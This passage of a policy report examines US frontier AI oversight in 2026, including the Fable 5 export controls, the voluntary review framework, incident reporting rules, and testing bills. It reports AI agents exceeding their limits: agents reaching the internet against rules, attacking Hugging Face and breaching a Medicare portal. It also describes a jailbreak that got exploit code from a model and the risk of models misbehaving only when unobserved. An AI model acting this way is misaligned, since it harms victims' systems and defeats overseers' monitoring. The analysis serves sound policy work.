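Officials soon began to discuss government review. According to the advocacy group Encode, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in early May that an executive order might require future models to go through a process until they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". A day after newspapers first reported the plans, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

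The order that officials drafted was much milder. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Even this version failed, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. On 21 May, the White House called off the signing about three hours before it was due, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on the fear of some in the industry that voluntary review would become de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government consent although no statute requires it. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Other supporters of the president wanted more regulation, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for mandatory testing days earlier.

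Five days after the cancellation, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that the government would still get involved in AI without the order. Officials would seek access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. When a dangerous model appeared, the White House would have to improvise under heavy political pressure and would probably overreach.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The consulting firm BGR identified two notable changes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

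The order published by the White House gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days. Finally, it could work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which would get the model early to strengthen their defences. The government's 30 days would come before the partners got the model, so the public might have to wait longer than that.

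Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it does not forbid officials to use other laws. Section 5 preserves departments' existing statutory powers and adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Section 3(c) therefore gave developers no legal protection against export controls.

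In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden also saw limits to how voluntary the framework would be. The order set no penalty for staying out, but they warned that companies that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and almost two months before the framework was due. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work.

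On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

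The government did not disclose the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the 2018 act as the most likely authority. Commerce had often sent private letters under that act to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The breadth of this letter was unprecedented, as it covered every foreign national in the world and two products that had previously needed no export licence.

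Most of what is known about the reason for the directive comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says it repeated that demonstration with eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all produced the same result. If so, shutting down Fable 5 removed very little capability that other models did not also have.

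The government may have had other evidence, but it published none at the time, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified. Either way, the order was a poor tool, because a jailbreak works for Americans too, and an order limited to the faulty safeguard would have left hundreds of millions of users with a working product.

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell the company it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, while Anthropic continued to negotiate wider access to Mythos 5. The controls had lasted 18 days. No court had reviewed them and they had no expiry date, so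 it was up to the department that had imposed them to decide when they ended.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for tests. It is unclear which of these steps influenced the decision. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick giving as his reason a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches the wrong people. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what Anthropic changed to satisfy the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. Lutnick also wrote that officials had worked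 with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" suggests licensing, which the president had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, it instead released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this. The company called it a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. TechSpot, summarising a report by The Information, said officials would approve customers case by case.

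The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The company had waited 12 days for consent that no statute required.

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace such improvised arrangements with a repeatable process. In early August a White House official said it was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies and told them it would remain unpublished.

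People briefed at those meetings described the framework's main terms to reporters. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials from several agencies take part in each review, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment and employees have only limited access to it. The limit on employee access could be important because earlier proposals often overlooked companies' own use of unreleased models, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. But it applies only to models that developers submit, and companies were told to submit versions close to launch, so a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face would probably never enter the process.

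The framework does not cover open-weight models. This spares their developers a review, but it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. A company that was not briefed may decline to take part because it does not know the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking benchmark could help both attackers and developers who want to game it. The June order classified the benchmark for that sort of reason, but not the framework. The advocacy groups that wrote to Trump on 9 September accepted that officials might withhold some portions, and asked for the standards, structure and operating details.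 ARI's co-signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The accord that companies signed on 29 September deals with their internal controls, so it does not answer the groups' questions about government review.

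### Critics on the left and right

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In the think tank's view, the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's compliance two weeks later shows that the threat worked.

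*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches much the same diagnosis and calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño considers it worse in some ways than formal licensing. The FDA, for example, follows an established procedure and must tie its decisions to specific risks, whereas nobody outside the government knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous or what made it safe again. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also described a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

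The evidence for the diagnosis is good but thin, consisting mainly of one order and one request. OpenAI may have complied out of fear, because it shared some of the government's concerns, or because, as it said, it expected cooperation to bring a quicker launch. The Fable case gives weaker support to Londoño's claim that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the tests. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test the model's safeguards, but the government still shut the model down. The case shows that taking part in testing did not assure a developer that it could keep its model on the market.

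The critics agree that Congress should act, but they want different laws. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. ARI wants more extensive regulation, with mandatory government standards, testing before release, independent compliance checks and a clear procedure for pausing a model in the most serious cases. Londoño rejects FDA-style approval but asks for a "statutorily bound regime" that applies only to significant risks and firmly limits regulators. Anthropic's position is close to the Center's. On the day of the shutdown, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

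### A missing regulator or a dangerous power

Supporters of a regulator can say that the lack of a licensing law did not keep the government out of the market in June. The administration had promised not to create licensing and had no statute for it, yet it still took a model away from hundreds of millions of people. Any government that believes a model threatens national security will probably look for a way to stop it, and without a law designed for the purpose, it will use whatever law is at hand. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned of improvised overreach after Trump cancelled the order. Their warning came true within three weeks, even though he had signed the order by then.

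A well-designed statute could have required officials to give written reasons on 12 June, which would have let Anthropic present its comparison with other models before losing its customers. It could have let officials order a repair to the safeguard instead of barring foreigners. It could also have allowed an appeal to a court and made the order lapse unless officials renewed it. CAISI, which belongs to the department that sent the letter, might have tested the jailbreak first. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

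Opponents can reply that the officials who made this decision would also have appointed the head of any new agency. With a licensing statute, they could have kept Fable 5 off the market from the start and defended the decision more easily in court. Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since February, when the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk, so some observers suspected that the order was political. A formal process could also cause more delay than the improvised one. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, while a routine 30-day review would delay every covered model, including the harmless ones.

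The supporters have the stronger argument on procedure. The worst features of the episode were the secret reasons, the ill-fitting order and the lack of any appeal, and all three came from using export law for a purpose it was not written for. But Congress could correct them without creating a regulator, by amending the export statute to require published reasons, time limits and court review when the government restricts a widely used AI model.

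Such an amendment would still leave gaps unrelated to the Fable dispute. No federal statute requires a developer to test a model before release, to let anyone else test it, or to tell the government what it has found. The White House learned what Mythos could do in April because Anthropic chose to test the model and disclose the results.

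## Incident reporting, registration and published safety plans

The lightest powers proposed for a frontier AI regulator would only let it require information from developers. A developer would have to identify itself, publish its safety plans and report serious failures, but would not need permission to train or release a model. California already imposes most of these duties through SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar ones from January 2027, and several federal bills would extend them nationwide.

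SB 53 is deliberately modest. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. To meet objections, SB 53's sponsors then dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic supported the resulting bill, but several industry groups still opposed it.

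### What each duty reveals

A regulator can use a register to see who is building frontier models, who owns those companies and whom to call in an emergency. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would require large frontier developers to file this information every year. A private company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years, which could reveal a foreign investor that wanted to stay unnoticed. A developer operating without a current filing would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete filing, so the requirement is not a form of licensing.

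The FRONTIER Act would register only developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, so a well-funded research company that sells nothing could remain unregistered. Senator Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would register models instead of companies. Officials would know about every frontier model on the market, but not about those developers use only internally. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file details of their ownership, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). New York has already opened its register, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

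Published safety frameworks let outsiders compare what a developer does with what it promised. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will evade oversight. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a promise quietly when a rival pulls ahead. The developer must also follow its own framework, so breaking a promise in it violates state law.

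California lets each developer decide what to promise. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards, and a company with a vague plan can comply more easily than one with a demanding plan. The FRONTIER Act would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model when it releases the model, with basic facts such as its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies already publish much of this in model cards or system cards, which the law accepts. The law goes beyond existing practice by requiring large developers to include the risk assessment and by prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the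 developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

These reports are due only at release, so they don't cover models that a developer never releases. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Employees can tell a regulator what their managers have missed or would rather not report. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents breaking the rules nearly two months before the company's leaders understood the danger. SB 53 protects employees who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give employees who report a concern monthly updates on the investigation.

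The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. An engineer on a product team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of law, but many dangers in frontier AI development don't break any law.

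The FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the bill gives them no avenue to report violations. An employee could report a safety incident through the confidential channel open to any member of the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for doing so. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which the bill was developed, did prohibit retaliation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

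### Comparing the incident rules

Lawmakers disagree most about incident reports, because they have to decide how serious an event has to be before a developer must report it. The table compares the main rules. None of the federal proposals is law.

| Rule | What counts | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; unauthorised access to weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
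| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Broadly the same as California | Discovery | 72 hours | State authorities | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Great American AI Act draft | Similar, but without the need for actual harm; omits deception | Discovery | 15 days | CAISI | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Catastrophic harm; unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; deception, as in California | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million per violation per day |
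| Representative Moran's bill | Attempts to evade control or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; near misses | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per day |
| Senator Warner's bill | Events that materially increase the danger to people, property or the environment, or to an AI system's security | Nothing | No limit, as reporting is voluntary | NIST | None |
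| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Awareness that the model was involved | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

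SB 53, the Great American draft and the FRONTIER Act all shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's fixed deadlines apply only to models that pose a systemic risk. These deadlines come from a code of practice that developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

For the most part, California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident only after someone has been hurt. If spies copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to a death or injury. An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents, and the Assembly committee lists the narrowing to actual harm among the concessions to opponents.

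Harm is an easier test to apply, because a company can usually tell whether someone has been injured, whereas its engineers may disagree about whether they have lost control of a model. But officials most need to hear about a theft before the thief uses the weights, when they can still warn likely targets. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for theft and loss of control. It does not define loss of control, so developers would have to guess how serious an escape must be to require a report.

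Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) goes furthest. It covers dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. A developer that found its model could speed up attacks on critical infrastructure would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department. If the bill had been law in April and the department had designated Mythos as a covered model, Anthropic would have had to disclose the model's hacking ability. The bill also covers near misses in which luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious harm. In PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), Moran says the aim is to give the government the information it needs to act quickly.

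The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day, so a 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen two days after the announcement. But the internal team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to their company. On that reading, OpenAI's seven-day deadline under Moran's bill would have fallen in early June, about a month before the tests resumed. Officials would then have had time to ask about the warning, though they might not have understood it any better than OpenAI's leaders did.

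### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

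Under every mandatory rule, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, not from when it happens. The next table therefore assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI knew about the breach by 30 June. It also assumes that each rule was in force and covered the model.

| Rule | Would the breach count? | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, as it caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage | None; 15 July if it counted |
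| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably not, for the same reason | None; 3 July if it counted |
| Great American AI Act draft | Possibly, as loss of control | 15 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, as loss of control | 3 July |
| Moran's bill | Very probably, as an attempt to gain unauthorised access | 7 July |
| Warner's bill | Possibly, but the developer could choose not to report it | None |
| EU rules | Probably not, as the effects were minor and outside the EU | None; 5 July if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach |

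SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in June, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach to anyone. The main exception is if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get round its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The leading American law on frontier AI incidents could therefore fail to cover a break-in at a government health portal, which is strong evidence that California's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow.

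The deadlines also depend on how well a developer monitors its agents. If OpenAI had discovered the breach only on 31 August, the same rules would have required a report by 3 September (72 hours), 7 September (7 days) or 15 September (15 days). Even under a strict deadline, the news might then have come only a little sooner than it did.

A prompt report might not have reached Australia either. Under the American rules, developers report to American authorities, and none of the incident clauses requires them to warn the victim. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports on, and Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department share them with other federal agencies, but neither gives a foreign government any right to receive them. Lawmakers could easily add a duty to notify whoever runs the affected system. Data breach laws already require companies to notify people whose records have leaked. Here, such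 a duty could have let the Australians check the portal for damage in July.

### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines.

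The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot revoke licences, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove details that could identify the reporter and publish a selection in a searchable database. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within 10 days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and can subpoena evidence.

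Sen. Warner's office (2026) says the voluntary reporting system in his bill follows the aviation model. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could send reports to NIST, which would publish anonymised accounts and identify causes. This could help developers learn from one another's mistakes, as United's warning might have helped TWA. But the bill copies only the voluntary part of the aviation system and does not create a body that must investigate serious accidents.

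Anonymity would also be harder to achieve. It works in aviation because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but readers could easily guess which of half a dozen frontier developers had lost control of 1,200 agents. Pilots also decide for themselves whether to report a mistake, whereas a company's lawyers and executives would decide for its engineers. A confidential channel for individual engineers, with legal immunity for honest mistakes, would be closer to what made aviation reporting work.

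American cybersecurity law offers a closer model for mandatory reports. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), operators of services such as power and water must report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Courts cannot admit the reports as evidence, and regulators cannot base a penalty solely on them. If a company does not report, CISA can subpoena the information, which then loses much of this protection, so a company that expects to be found out does better to report first.

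CIRCIA requires reports from victims, who often don't know who attacked them. Hugging Face could describe the break-in, but OpenAI had the records that identified its agents. Regulators need reports from both developers and victims, because a developer may not know how much damage its agents did and a victim may not know that an AI system was involved.

CIRCIA has been slow to take effect. Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to finish the detailed rules, and the agency missed the deadline. One difficulty was that its 2024 draft would have covered more than 300,000 organisations. A frontier AI rule would cover a tiny fraction of that, so regulators could consult every company affected.

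### Silence, noise and staffing

A developer may keep quiet about an incident if it fears lawsuits and lost customers more than the penalty for silence. Suppose an incident would cost the developer $40 million if it became public, whether through its own report or a leak, and that there is a 1 in 4 chance of a leak within 90 days. If the developer stays silent, its expected cost is a quarter of the sum of that $40 million and the penalty. The table applies the maximum penalties and treats the unreported incident as one violation.

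| Rule | Maximum penalty after 90 days | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $10.25 million | $40 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $90 million | $32.5 million | $40 million |
| Moran's bill | $180 million | $55 million | $40 million |

With these numbers, only Moran's bill makes reporting an incident cheaper than not reporting it. Lawmakers can also reduce the cost of reporting through confidentiality and limits on lawsuits. If that cost fell to $15 million, the FRONTIER Act's penalty would also be large enough, but California's would not. Some companies will report anyway, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

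Moran's bill combines high penalties with strong protection for developers that file reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, although victims could still sue with evidence obtained independently. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting rule or to deal with a risk to national security or public safety.

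That protection could make it hard for a regulator to act on a report. If a report revealed that a developer's monitoring did not work, the agency could order improvements only if it could show that the order fell within the public safety exception, and the developer might dispute that in court. Aviation handles this better, because the FAA can use near-miss reports to change procedures for everyone without punishing the pilots who file them.

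Even well-designed penalties and protections could lead developers to inadvertently train models to hide misbehavior. A developer that must report every escape attempt has a reason to train its models to stop trying. This training might work, but it might instead produce a model that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. Reports would fall in both cases, so officials should not treat a decline as proof of safety.

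Broad definitions could also bury serious incidents under trivial ones. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and in one of every 10,000 the agent tries to get round a restriction. Read literally, Moran's bill could require 100 reports a day from that company alone. Under the bill, the Commerce Department must minimise duplication and undue burden, so it might ask for a monthly count of attempts that the developer's controls blocked and require individual reports only when an agent reached an outside system. The counts could show whether a new model tries to get round restrictions more often than the last one. A reporting system can also handle a high volume of reports. NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, and its analysts screen them for urgent hazards before choosing which to study in depth.

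Staffing is harder to solve. California sends its reports to an agency that mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. SB 53 requires the agency to review every report and, from January 2027, to give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year. The FRONTIER Act would also require officials to review every developer's report, but the fees it charges would pay only for the register. A report would have to contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary required more by regulation. The bill's incident provisions don't give officials the power to subpoena records or question engineers. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department do both, but only to check compliance with the reporting rule.

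The federal government has already tried investigating digital incidents without such powers. In 2022 it created the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 the board published a detailed account of how hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service and criticised the company's security culture. The board could not compel evidence, and it existed under an executive order rather than its own statute. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were still investigating a major intrusion into telephone networks.

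A unit for frontier AI could be small, because serious incidents should be far rarer than aviation near misses. It would still need engineers who can interpret an agent's records, and a legal right to see those records. METR and Redwood could review the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access.

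## Mandatory testing and independent audits

An incident report contains only what the developer noticed. Testing and audit laws would give outsiders a legal right to examine the model or the company's records and look for problems themselves. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. As of early December 2026, Congress had several bills on testing and audits before it but had passed none.

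### Testing a model, auditing a company

Testers set a model tasks to learn what it can do, such as exploiting a software flaw, and how it behaves, such as whether it stays inside its assigned computer systems. Auditors examine the company that developed the model. They read records and interview staff to find out whether the company ran the tests it committed to in its safety framework, protected its model weights and reported what the law requires. Approval is a separate step, in which an authority decides whether to permit a release.

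A developer can pass an audit and still release a dangerous model if it commits to very little in its framework. Before the Hugging Face attack, outside tests might have shown that OpenAI's research model would break out of its environment, and an audit might have shown that a team could notice agents breaking the rules without the company's leaders learning how serious the violations were.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails testing should stay off the market. But test results are useful even if the regulator can't block a release. Officials who know what a model can do can warn power companies and hospitals, press the developer to fix the model, or gather evidence for an emergency order. A mistaken result also does less damage if it doesn't automatically block a release.

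### What testers need

Testers need the model early enough for the developer to act on what they find. But developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so early testing may cover a version that nobody will use. One solution is to test a near-final version at length, then briefly check the final one.

Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the refusals. AISI switched off the filters on GPT-6 Astra for this reason. Testers then have to repeat some of the work with the safeguards on, because the public uses that version.

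Computing power matters because a model may succeed only after many attempts. Suppose it can break into a certain system once in every 1,000 tries. A tester with enough computing power for ten tries has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while a foreign government with enough for 10,000 is almost certain to get in.

Some tests require more access than a chat window or programming interface provides. Testers with a model's weights can retrain it to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (the Secure AI Act) would give the NSA access to the weights, configuration files and software needed to run a model. If the NSA kept copies from every leading developer, it would become an obvious target for spies. Testers could instead work on the developer's computers, but the developer might then be able to watch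 them.

Some staff need security clearances because details of nuclear weapons and secret hacking methods are classified. The board that would design the Secure AI Act's tests would include outside experts, and every member would need a top-secret clearance. That would exclude many good candidates, because the US government generally clears only citizens and many leading AI researchers come from abroad.

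The Secure AI Act allows 21 days for testing, the June executive order up to 30, and a later Warner bill at least 45. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited a rate of six new models in three months. At that rate, a 21-day review would mean testing an average of one or two models at once, and a 45-day review would mean testing three. King & Spalding point out that the Secure AI Act does not require a model's release to wait until the NSA finishes testing, or provide a way to settle disputes over the results.

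Finally, testers need to be free to publish their findings. If they can report only to the developer and a few officials, customers and other researchers cannot check their work. The Secure AI Act would let the NSA limit what researchers publish when necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. An exception for classified information is hard to avoid, but a developer might use the one for proprietary information to hide an embarrassing result. Secrecy already affects the government's voluntary reviews. In August, Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues questioned the "opaque standards" that officials used in them, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

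### The bills in Congress

The table compares the main American designs.

| Measure | Who examines what | Timing | Power over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | The NSA tests the model | At least 21 days before release | None; the NSA's advice is voluntary | Not law |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | A board in the Commerce Department gets access to the model | At least 45 days before release | No power to block, but the board sets enforceable standards | Not law; blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
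| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | The Energy Department tests the model | Before deployment | Developers must submit information before they deploy | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Private auditors examine the company | Every year, with continuous assessment of the largest developers | Emergency orders only | Not law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors examine the company | Every year from 2028 | None through the audit | Law |

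Warner introduced the Secure AI Act in July as part of a larger package. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can stop. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, which would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. The July bill's board would only design tests and recommend good practice. The September bill would also give early access to the new board instead of to an intelligence agency.

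Neither bill appears to let officials veto a release. The September bill might come close in practice if the board's standards were strict and the penalties for missing them severe. Under the milder July bill, a developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. That minimum is about 7 per cent of daily revenue for a company that only just meets SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and trivial for the leading developers. Before enforcing the law, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to fix the violation, which would require both withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

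Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the September bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". The Fable 5 episode gives this objection some force, since the Commerce Department had shut down a model in June without publishing its reasons. But the bill's main tool is access to information, which is harder to abuse than the power to shut down a product. Cruz is also working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat released her own framework in October.

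Compulsory testing has supporters in both parties. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and the Republican Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored it. When Trump signed the order setting voluntary cyber reviews in June 2026, Hawley supported it but said he "would go farther" and make the reviews mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

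Their bill would have the Energy Department start an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes standardised tests, some of them classified, for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests would look for signs of loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. They would also cover serious harm to civil liberties and competition, which is much harder to measure in a laboratory. The department is a plausible host because its national laboratories already have supercomputers and staff cleared for nuclear secrets.

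According to ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the bill would require developers to submit information to the department before deploying a model. It would not require the model to pass a test. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, welcomed the bill as a foundation for governing the technology.

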